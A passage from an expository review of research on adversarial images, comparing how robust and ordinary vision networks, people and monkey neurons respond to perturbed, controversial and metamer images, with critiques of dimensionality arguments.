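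People relied on a band of frequencies about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Earlier studies had found the same width for recognising letters and simple stripes. The networks' band was two to four times as wide. For a band centred on 32 cycles per picture, one octave runs from about 23 to 45 cycles, and four octaves run from 8 to 128. Noise at 100 cycles would disrupt a network with the four-octave band but barely change a person's answers.

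Networks can learn to classify images from fine detail alone. Photographs look plain grey to people after a filter removes everything coarser, yet networks trained on the filtered images can still classify about half of ImageNet correctly. This fits the idea that networks use patterns that people do not, particularly since adversarial perturbations tend to be strongest at high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed such results as further evidence that networks use predictive features that make no sense to people.

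The width, centre and sensitivity of the band together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among networks trained on attacked images, and for 51% of the variation in shape bias across networks. Training on attacked images made networks more robust, but it also made their bands wider and so less like the human one. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be even more robust. Their own correlations for this kind of training link wider bands to greater robustness, so researchers would need to test the suggestion by narrowing the band directly.

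### What unlimited time and practice could change

All of these accounts allow unhurried people to name most perturbed pictures correctly, because people rely on shapes and other robust features, which a small perturbation leaves largely intact. High human accuracy therefore can't show which account is right. The accounts differ more in what they predict about the slight bias that remains when people compare two versions of a picture.

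If a perturbation contains real evidence for the target class, people who can see it might be slightly inclined to choose that class, and this inclination may persist when they look longer. A perturbation that exploits a bug in one network should not have this effect, although it could still make the picture harder to see. Superposition and artefacts would affect people only to the extent that the brain stores or processes features as the network does.

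Veerabadran and colleagues could test this by repeating their paired task with Nakkiran's perturbations at the same size. If the bias came from features that networks share, it should disappear. If it stayed, people would have to be responding to something other than those features.

Participants in Subramanian and colleagues' study had as long as they wanted and still relied on a band of detail one octave wide, so extra time does not seem to make people use a much wider range. But the study had no brief-viewing condition, so it can't show whether the band widens at all with time.

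Practice could matter more than time. People who can see a pattern but ignore it might learn to use it if someone told them after each answer whether they were right. Subramanian and colleagues gave each participant 50 practice trials with such feedback, but only to teach the task, and did not report whether it changed the band. In the CIFAR-10 version of the wrong-label experiment, networks learned from 50,000 pictures, which would take a person about 69 hours to see once at five seconds each.

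A shorter course would have to make the patterns easier to see, for example by showing the perturbation alone with its contrast increased. After training, participants could try to name the target class of new perturbations from the same network, then of perturbations from a different network, and finally the class of ordinary photographs from their fine detail alone, again with the contrast increased. The skill should carry over to all three tests if the patterns are real features of the classes, but only to the first if they are quirks of one network.

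Even successful training might not make people as precise as a network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that features that let a network identify one class only narrowed the options for people. Trained viewers might learn that a certain speckle suggests an animal but still be unable to tell which one.

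## How robust training changes what people see in the images

Teaching people to use the faint patterns that a network relies on would take a lot of practice, if it worked at all. Researchers have had more success training networks to stop relying on those patterns. The images that fool these robust networks look different from ordinary adversarial images, and they can change what most people report seeing.

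### How adversarial training works

The usual method is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in its standard form in 2018. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

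With the weights fixed, the inner part looks for the change δ to picture x that raises the loss most. The outer part then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered picture its original label, y. Each picture needs a new attack every time it is used in training, because the weights have changed since the last one. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of gradient search. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used seven steps per picture for two of their three robust networks and ten for the third. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

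They limited the total change to a picture, measured as in the wrong-label experiment above. Dividing this total by 388, the square root of the number of pixel values, gives the typical change per value on a scale of 0 to 1. A total change of 3 means each value typically changes by about 2 levels out of 255, and 30 means about 20 levels.

This training changes which features a network uses. In the earlier example of one strong feature and 400 weak ones, an attack changed the weak ones so that they favored a wrong answer. A network trained on attacked inputs therefore does better if it gives such features almost no weight, however many there are.

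The best attack on a linear scorer changes each input according to its weight, so the perturbation shows which cues the scorer uses. When the weights are spread over thousands of faint cues, the perturbation looks like speckle. Adversarial training leaves only the strong cues. In a photograph, these are arrangements of many pixels, such as the outline of an ear or a beak, so an attack that has to change them draws ears and beaks. Real networks are not linear, and this analysis includes nothing about human vision. Adversarial training removes cues that a small change can reverse, but only an experiment can show whether people use the robust features that remain.

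### Changes that most viewers report

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online for their nine-animal task. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions of it, trained with total changes of up to 1, 3 and 10. The perturbations from the ordinary model failed to push people's answers towards the target.

The version trained at 3 had the largest effect. When the attack could make a total change of 30 and only had to cause a wrong answer, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against a chance level of 11%. The researchers corrected both figures for careless answers, which they estimated from trials with an obvious blue circle or triangle. Blending the photograph with one of the target animal, within the same limit, did not have this effect.

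Smaller changes had weaker effects, but with a total change of 9, or about 6 levels per value, people still named the target in more than a tenth of their answers. The network trained at 1 was much less useful for steering people, and the one trained at 10 was slightly less efficient than the one trained at 3. More robust training therefore doesn't always make a network more useful to an attacker trying to influence what people see.

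The choice of starting picture mattered little. The success rate was 51% starting from other photographs of the same nine kinds of animal, 55% from miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% from random noise, although the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some animals.

People were still harder to mislead than networks. For a fair comparison, the researchers compared people with a second robust network, which was trained from a different random start and which the attack had not targeted. People made the same share of errors as this network only when the change to the image was about twice as large. The gap had been far wider with ordinary networks.

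People saw each image for 200 ms, without a mask, and then had unlimited time to answer. In follow-up tests with exposures from 100 to 800 ms, the share of spoiled answers stayed largely the same. An exposure of 800 ms allows two or three eye movements and is well past the point at which monkeys' extra difficulty with the "challenge" images described earlier had disappeared. The robust ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so if feedback protected people from attacks on one-pass networks in general, the attacks' effect should have faded as the exposure grew.

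No condition allowed unlimited viewing. The three people who labelled Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked photographs had unlimited time and still made many errors, but those pictures were tiny and preselected, so we can't infer from them how the 60% would change with longer viewing.

### Fitting the attack to the brain

An attacker can also use brain recordings to decide what to change in an image. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, recorded from face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. They added a layer to an ordinary ResNet-101 to predict the responses of 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. They then altered photographs of human faces until the predicted responses matched the average pattern for monkey faces. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which kept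 fine speckle out of the altered images.

People saw each picture for 1 or 1.5 seconds (the article gives both figures), with no masking image, and chose between "human face" and "monkey face". At the largest perturbation, a typical change of 28 levels, they called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. With blurring, noise and other untargeted damage of the same size, they did so at most 14% of the time. An attack on 14 ordinary networks at once had essentially no effect on people, even at this size.

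Yuan and colleagues estimate that the best method needed a typical change of about 27 levels to succeed on half of the human faces. An attack on the ordinary networks needed only about 1.4 levels. They acknowledge that part of this nineteen-fold gap comes from the attacker's better knowledge of the networks.

The monkeys looked at a fixed point while each picture appeared for 100 ms, without classifying it. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the kind of face shown from the monkeys' neural activity. These classifiers were about 98% accurate on unaltered faces but labeled only 19% of the altered human faces as monkey faces. A method that used an image generator to turn human faces into monkey faces raised this slightly to 21%, but the rate was still 16% when the researchers flipped this method's changes upside down. The neural evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence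 from people's answers.

Blending images sometimes changed the category people saw, without any model of the brain. People answered "human" 77% of the time when monkey faces were blended with suitably aligned human faces. They saw a face 94% of the time when noise was blended with a human face, but this is hardly a mistake, since the blended image does contain a faint face.

### Attacking single neurons

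People's answers might be stable because the neurons behind them are stable, or because the brain combines many neurons that are individually easy to disturb. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the response of individual recording sites in a monkey's IT cortex. Each site picks up several neighbouring neurons. They defined the sensitivity of site i as

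sᵢ(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ,

where rᵢ is the site's response and σᵢ is how much that response usually varies between unaltered pictures. Dividing by σᵢ lets the researchers compare neurons with the units of a network.

Because the researchers could not compute gradients through the brain, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the recordings and attacked this copy. They showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, used its responses to improve the copy, and repeated the cycle over six days. For a total change of 1 to the image, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

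The 21 sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of robust networks. The sites' true sensitivity could only be higher, because the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect copy. On average, a total change of about 2.5, or less than 2 levels per value, was enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category excite it as strongly as its favourite category did. With a total change of 10, the sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite categories.

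Changes of this kind can be almost invisible. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether the pictures were identical. For a total change of 1, participants answered with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers suggest either that human recognition is less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects such errors when it combines signals from many neurons. The nine-animal task supports the first explanation for large perturbations. The second fits better for a total change of 2.5, because people needed changes several times larger before even a tenth of their answers moved to a chosen target. An attack on one site also leaves thousands of others largely able to signal the original object, so a site-by-site comparison can't show whether the monkey's recognition as a whole is more or less robust than a network's.

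In a later experiment, reported in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) chose a pattern of activity across about ten IT sites and searched for an image change that would produce it. If Δ is the list of changes in the sites' responses and û is the intended direction, the search favours image changes with a large Δ · û and penalises movement in any other direction beyond a small allowance. They again used a robust ResNet-50. They fitted it overnight to responses to some 10,000 photographs and tested the new images the next day.

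In tests with three monkeys, the images typically shifted neural activity 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times as far as in unwanted directions. The unwanted shifts differed from picture to picture, so when averaged over many pictures, the intended shift was about five times as large as the unwanted ones. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 on the pictures aimed at it. The researchers also drew the MIT logo, column by column, in the activity of six sites, and the recordings showed a recognisable version of it.

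They describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but judged this by eye and collected no reports from people or monkeys. They suggest that many different states of IT cortex may go with the same visual experience. That is possible, but IT cortex has around 10 million neurons, and strongly changing the activity at ten sites may leave most of the signal from the rest unchanged. So strong control of a few neurons is not evidence that the animal saw something different.

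### Why robust networks make better guides

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes monkey experiments by Jacob Prince and colleagues in which leading networks predicted brain activity about equally well but differed when researchers used them to control it. Reznik and colleagues cite the work as showing that robust networks control neurons better than ordinary ones.

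In an earlier report, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to the same sites in the face-selective areas of two monkeys. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps intended to lower or raise a site's firing. In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and the measured firing averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second it averaged 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network's changes emphasised the contours of faces, whereas the ordinary network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. The averages come from only the five most reliable sites in each monkey, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern from five monkeys and ten networks, including robust vision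 transformers.

A network can predict a neuron's responses well and still fail to control them. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* attributes this to how little natural pictures vary in their fine detail. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a weight of 1, and the fitted network learns that weight correctly but also gives a fine feature a mistaken weight of 3. If the coarse feature has a variance of 1 across photographs and the fine one a variance of 0.001, the mistake adds an error variance of only 3² × 0.001 = 0.009, so the predictions look nearly perfect. But an attack designed with the network changes the two features in proportion to their weights (1, 3), so most of the change goes into detail that the neuron ignores. The neuron's response shifts by 1/√10, or about 32%, of what a correct attack of the same size would achieve.

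Nobody has tested this reasoning on people's answers to perturbed pictures, but it may also apply to hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found that a robust network predicted activity in the human auditory cortex better than an ordinary one when sounds were synthesised to make the two networks' predictions differ, but they found no difference for natural sounds.

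### Do robust networks follow a video as people do?

Researchers can also compare robust networks with human vision without using attacks. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured how networks respond to video. The version posted in October 2026 mostly covers networks from 2022 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

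Let xₜ be the list of numbers that represents frame t, either the pixels themselves or the activity in some layer of a network. The step between frames is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ).

If a bright dot moves one pixel to the right in each frame, the pixel values in three successive frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The angle between the first change and the second is 120 degrees. If a system instead recorded the dot's position, as 1, 2 and 3, the angle would be 0 and the next position would be easy to predict. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixels.

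Harrington and colleagues found that every adversarially trained object-recognition network had a straighter output than its ordinary counterpart, and most of these outputs were also straighter than the pixels. The ordinary recognition networks, including standard vision transformers, had the most curved outputs. In a test on unfamiliar videos, the probability that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the correct label also varied less from frame to frame.

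Nobody had trained these networks to straighten videos, which makes the result more informative than another test with attacked pictures. Networks that were robust in other ways did not straighten the videos, including those that coped well with blur, noise and similar damage and those designed to tolerate small shifts of the picture. Adversarial training also did not straighten the output of networks that outline objects, but the researchers expected no benefit because an outline has to follow every movement.

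Adversarial training could straighten a network's path without bringing its categories closer to people's. If the network's response to each frame contains a large random jitter, the steps between frames mostly reflect the jitter, and the angle between successive steps tends towards 120 degrees. Adversarial training dampens responses to small changes, so it could straighten the path just by removing this jitter. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people, and the disagreements Reznik and colleagues found also suggest this.

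### Is the viewer wrong, or has the picture changed?

By the usual rule, if most people with no time pressure call an altered picture of a dog a bird, it has become a picture of a bird and nobody has been fooled. Gaziv and colleagues instead describe their 2023 images as "wormholes", short routes from one category to a very different one. They estimated that random changes of up to 30 in total do not affect people's answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, so the altered picture is still much closer to the original than to an average picture of the target category. The changes to the 2018 images could be even larger, up to 48.7 by Guo and colleagues' conversion, yet they raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

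These comparisons show that human vision is far more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same size, but they don't rule out adding a new object with a total of 30. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, point out that anyone can change people's answers with a total above about 20 by pasting in a picture of the target, without using a network. If a pasted patch differs from what it covers as much as two photographs usually do, a total of 30 is enough to change (30/130)² ≈ 5% of the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is a square about 52 pixels wide, which is large enough for a small but recognisable bird. The blended pictures in the 2023 study did not test this, because blending spreads the change over the whole picture.

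A similar doubt applies to the altered faces. Veerabadran and colleagues object that the changes in Yuan and colleagues' pictures were not subtle, and that viewers could make an educated guess about how someone else would answer. A viewer who notices a monkey's muzzle drawn on a human face may press "monkey" without mistaking the face for a monkey's.

When Gaziv and colleagues aimed one perturbation at two animals at once, people's answers often reflected both, so a single picture can contain recognisable features of several animals. The fixed list of answers hides this, because viewers cannot answer "a dog with a beak" even when that describes the picture correctly. Letting people describe the images freely, or point to the part that made them choose an answer, would help to show whether the picture had changed or the viewer was mistaken.

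The largest perturbations seem better described as changing the picture. Still, the results narrow the claim that people resist adversarial images. People resist perturbations computed on ordinary networks, but not every change of the same numerical size. Each measured threshold also depends on how well the attacker's network matches human vision, so an attacker with a closer match could find smaller changes that work.

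Smaller perturbations from robust networks would make a better test of whether people can be fooled. At a total change of about 9, most viewers still don't choose the target, so the original animal is probably still visible. If the minority who name the target kept doing so with unlimited time, and overlooked an animal that other viewers could plainly see, that would be stronger evidence that they had been fooled.

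## Where robust networks and people still disagree

Researchers can use robust networks to change images in ways that alter what people report seeing, but that doesn't show how often people and these networks would agree about other images. They can study the disagreements more directly by building images that the networks classify differently from one another and asking people what those images show.

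### Setting two networks against each other

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli*. A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks confidently label differently. At least one network must be wrong whatever the image shows, so researchers can make the image without knowing its correct label. In an ordinary adversarial attack, by contrast, they have to assume that changing the image doesn't change its true class.

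Ordinary test photographs don't distinguish well between networks, because accurate networks mostly classify them the same way, sometimes for different reasons. Golan and colleagues give the example of telling pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network that had learned to detect the camera would score well without using the animal's appearance.

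To find an image that network A labels 3 and network B labels 7, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

score = min{ P_A(3), 1 − P_A(7), P_B(7), 1 − P_B(3) }.

Here P_A(3) is the probability network A assigns to the image containing a 3. The researchers replaced the softmax with a separate probability for each label, so a network could assign a high probability to two digits at once or to none. If A gives 0.95 to "3" and 0.02 to "7", while B gives 0.90 to "7" but also 0.40 to "3", the score is only 0.60. They counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

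Thirty people rated 720 such images, made with nine digit networks, along with 100 ordinary digits. Another 60 people rated images made with seven CIFAR-10 networks. Both groups rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present in each image, so they too could report several classes or none.

When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, much like fooling images. One digit network had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and scraps of photographs, all labelled as non-digits, but it still detected digits in the meaningless-looking images. When one of the two digit networks had been trained on attacks that limit the total change to a picture, people could often make out traces of a digit, which tended to match the robust network's answer.

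However, robust networks were not the best predictors of people's ratings. On digits, the best predictor was a generative network, which picks the digit that best accounts for the image. On CIFAR-10, it was a hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. The two robust networks ranked next on CIFAR-10, and when Golan and colleagues considered only the controversial images, they could not distinguish these networks from the hybrid. For ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a plain classifier first trained on ImageNet. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

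The CIFAR-10 ratings probably overstate what people saw. In trial runs, some participants gave zero to every image that was not a natural photograph. The researchers therefore told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class, and offered a $5 bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Ratings collected this way, like forced choices, measure which class an image most resembles, even if the resemblance is weak.

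The method doesn't guarantee that either network is right. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an August 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong, though some less than others.

### Robust networks on images that look like objects

Pairs of robust networks produced many images that people could not recognise. These images show a failure of the networks, but they are a somewhat unfair test of the networks' boundary between lions and trucks, because a classifier usually has no way to reject an image that contains no object. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a version of the test that avoids this problem.

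They made the images with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. The researchers left the generator unchanged and searched for inputs to it: the 128 numbers, plus two more that set the blend between two classes. To make one network answer "lion" and another "race car", the search minimised

−log P_A(lion | x) − log P_B(race car | x),

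which approaches zero only if both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. An evolutionary program tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so a network with unreliable gradients could not appear more resistant than it was.

The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four had been trained on attacks of up to 4 levels out of 255. They form six pairs, and for each pair there are 56 ways to assign two different classes, one to each network, from the eight chosen, which ranged from golden retriever to garbage truck. The researchers ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008 (6 × 56 × 3). All the images contain object-like forms. The researchers inspected them informally and found some easy to recognise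 and others hard to describe.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, with ten people assigned to each image. They had no time limit and chose between the two networks' labels without knowing where the labels came from. They also marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Networks and images | Network matches a person's answer | Other people's majority matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks, on images made to target them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
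| The same, answers marked "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| The same, images on which all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% |
| The same four, on images targeting the other three | 64.6–72.0% | not given |
| 17 further robust networks, all images | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

Lack of time can't explain these disagreements, and neither can confusion about the images, since people agreed with one another on most of them.

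### What the 50% does and doesn't mean

The four scores in the first row had to average 50%. The two targeted networks always gave opposite answers to a two-option question, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The same is true of any subset of the answers, including the confident and unanimous ones. The average would have been 50% even if all four networks classified nearly all other images as people do.

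The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people better than the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by generating artificial answers from one network's predictions, with enough randomness to match how much real people disagree. That network then matched the answers on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images that targeted it, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real data, no network stood out. The most uneven split in people's answers within any pair was 58% to 42%, and no split differed reliably from an even one.

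The four networks were therefore about equally far from people on the images where they disagreed. The planned searches supplied 991 of the 1,008 images, so such images are easy to find by searching, but they may still be rare.

Reznik and colleagues also used a score that takes confidence into account. They ranked a person's answers by how certain the person was, and the network's answers by how strongly its output favoured one label. They multiplied the two ranks for each answer, made the product negative if the person and the network disagreed, and divided the sum of these products by its largest possible value. For example, if four answers have the same order in both rankings, and the person and the network agree only on the top two, simple agreement is 50% but the score is (16 + 9 − 4 − 1)/30 ≈ 0.67.

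On the images that targeted them, the two convolutional networks scored 0.148 and 0.102, both reliably above zero. The two transformers scored 0.074 and 0.021, and neither score was reliably above zero. The convolutional networks thus tended to have weaker preferences where they disagreed with people. But the differences between the four networks were not significant, so the scores are weak evidence that convolutional networks are closer to people.

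### Networks that the search did not target

Images that targeted other networks better show how far a robust network departs from human judgement. The researchers tested 17 more networks from the top of the RobustBench ranking, leaving out close relatives of the networks they had used to make the images. On average, these 17 matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time, whereas two people matched each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

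This comparison still favours people. The search picked images on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 networks had been trained on similar data in similar ways. A search for images on which people disagree would lower the 81.3%. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have weaknesses, which are hard to find because it is difficult to target a search at one viewer. A more neutral test would take images from the generator without using any network's or person's responses to select them.

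The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. A rough calculation indicates how much their errors overlap. Always giving the majority's answer would match 88.1% of people's individual answers. If a network's departures from the majority are spread evenly over the images, a score of 67.3% means it gives the majority's answer on about 73% of them. Two such networks with unrelated errors would agree on 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of images. The observed 67.2% is a little higher, so robust networks seem to share some errors, but many are specific to individual networks.

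Networks with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more with people, and neither did larger networks or those more accurate on unaltered photographs. This is only weak evidence that there is no link, because with 17 networks the study could detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more. The study also included no networks without robust training, so it can't show whether such training brings networks closer to people on these images, only that a large gap remains afterwards.

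Reznik and colleagues list further limits. All the networks were robust to the same kind of change, at most 4 levels per pixel value. The researchers used existing networks with different training recipes and had only one trained copy of each, so a difference between two networks could reflect chance in training rather than design. The results also come from only eight classes and one image generator.

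These disagreements are consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' success in steering people's answers with robust networks. Robust training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. Farther away, the rest of the training determines where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" lies. The generator's images are in that region, yet people easily agree about many of them.

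### Different images, same response

Researchers can also change an image while keeping a network's response the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to find out which differences between images don't affect a network's response. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a system. For example, two mixtures of light can look identical to people because they affect the eye's colour receptors equally.

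To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the activity A that a photograph produced in one layer. They then started from noise and adjusted its pixels, in 24,000 steps, to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ is the activity that the adjusted image produces in the same layer. They kept an image only if the activity matched far better than it does for random pairs of photographs, and if the network gave both images the same label. These are one-pass networks, so a match in one layer carries through to all later layers.

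If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name objects, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. Participants saw each image for 300 ms, followed by a mask, and then chose among 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. In earlier laboratory tests of the same task, people named 89% of natural photographs correctly. The researchers did not try longer exposures, but many of the metamers look like noise, so a longer look would probably not have helped much.

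With ten ordinary networks, people did well on metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the photograph, but scored almost at chance on those from the last layers. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Networks trained to rely less on texture did too, so texture bias can't be the main cause of the drop.

Robust training made the metamers easier for people to recognise for every kind of network and attack that Feather and colleagues tried. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Forcing an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth helped, but less than robust training did. But even with robust training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs.

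More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people found easier to recognise. Across 25 robust networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version removes fine detail before shrinking its internal image, which prevents false patterns. The other begins with a stage modelled on the brain area V1.

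A noise-like metamer is the reverse of a perturbed image, because the network classifies it as a cat while people do not. Robust training directly addresses only perturbed images, and its objective does not penalize the network for classifying static as a cat. Experiments have found that robust training partly corrects this error anyway, but it may not do so in every network.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which also mostly failed to recognise those from late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people and other networks could largely recognise the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and robust training seems to reduce this specific part. Reznik and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since networks agreed with people more often on images that targeted other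 networks.

Feather and colleagues doubt that individual people have hidden quirks of this kind. They reason that a recognition system need not have them, because several changes to the networks reduced them. Those changes show that a system can have fewer quirks than an ordinary network, but how many a person has is still unknown.

### Counting the dimensions of a class

Metamers show that a network gives the label "cat" to some images that look like noise, and one might ask how large the whole collection of such images is. Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli tried to measure it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, posted in March 2026. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as every possible image x to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

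{ x : P(c | x) > 0.9 }.

We can call this the accepted set. The researchers sampled it by starting from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spanned.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation in one direction is uncorrelated with variation in the others:

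participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

For images with only three pixel values, if the variances are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation lies along one direction. If the images vary along only one direction, the ratio is 1.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. The set of images that an ordinary network accepted as a given class had a participation ratio of about 3,060, while photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. On ImageNet, where a picture has 150,528 pixel values, the ratio was more than 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

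The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. Most samples looked like noise, but for some classes, samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as animals. For one network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horse, dog and deer, and their sets had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

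Salvatore and colleagues believe that these numbers explain why adversarial images exist. The more dimensions a set spans, the closer it comes to any given point, so a photograph of a dog will have an accepted "cat" nearby. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Its average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6,

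plus a term that matters only when d is very high. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the ellipsoid has no way to close that difference in the D − d directions it lacks. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 510 for an ellipsoid of 10 dimensions. In their simulation, it fell to about 50 for one that spanned every dimension.

The real networks followed the same trend. Starting from random noise, the search had to cover a squared distance of about 600 to reach an accepted image in the sets with the fewest dimensions, and close to zero in those with the most. Searches that started from photographs, as most attacks do, covered slightly shorter distances. Networks whose accepted sets were far from noise also had sets far from photographs.

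### How much of the dimension argument survives?

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on where the search began. Pure noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million samples of it, the number that Salvatore and colleagues drew, would have a measured participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

The samples from the ordinary network are thus nearly indistinguishable on this measure from the noise they started as. Their variances are also close to those of the starting noise, clustering near 0.1 in almost every direction, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, for the noise.

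This shows that an accepted "cat" lies close to almost any patch of static, which the distance measurements already show. When the search needs only a small step, the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. As the distance grows, patterns the network responds to gradually replace the noise, and the dimension falls. Robust training makes a network respond less to small changes, so it should lengthen the search and lower the measured dimension. The correlation across 18 networks could arise this way even if a low dimension does nothing to make a network robust.

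The 90% confidence threshold makes the networks harder to compare. An ordinary network often assigns at least 95% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs it classifies correctly, while robust networks typically assign 60% to 70%. The set measured for a robust network therefore leaves out most real photographs of the class. A lower threshold, matched to each network's usual confidence, would end the search sooner and probably give the robust networks a higher dimension.

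A set can also have nearly all the dimensions of the space without filling nearly all of it. No image can have more than 90% confidence for two classes at once, so the ten accepted sets of a CIFAR-10 network can't overlap, and on average each contains at most a tenth of the possible images. A set can still pass near every point, as streets pass near every house in a city while covering only part of the ground.

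The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because no people were tested. The ratio of 10 describes photographs of a class, but people also assign many other images to that class, including photographs with a little noise added. If people still see a cat after any small change to a photograph of one, then the set of images they call a cat extends in all 3,072 directions, and in the strict mathematical sense it has as many dimensions as the network's set.

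This barely changes the participation ratio, because the ratio depends on how much the images vary in each direction. Suppose photographs of a class vary equally in 10 directions, and each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the variances add up to 192. Random noise of up to 8 levels on every pixel value would raise the ratio only from 10 to about 10.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 levels, would raise it to 13, and doubling that standard deviation would raise it to 27. Slightly perturbed photographs therefore don't bring the ratio close to the robust networks' 250.

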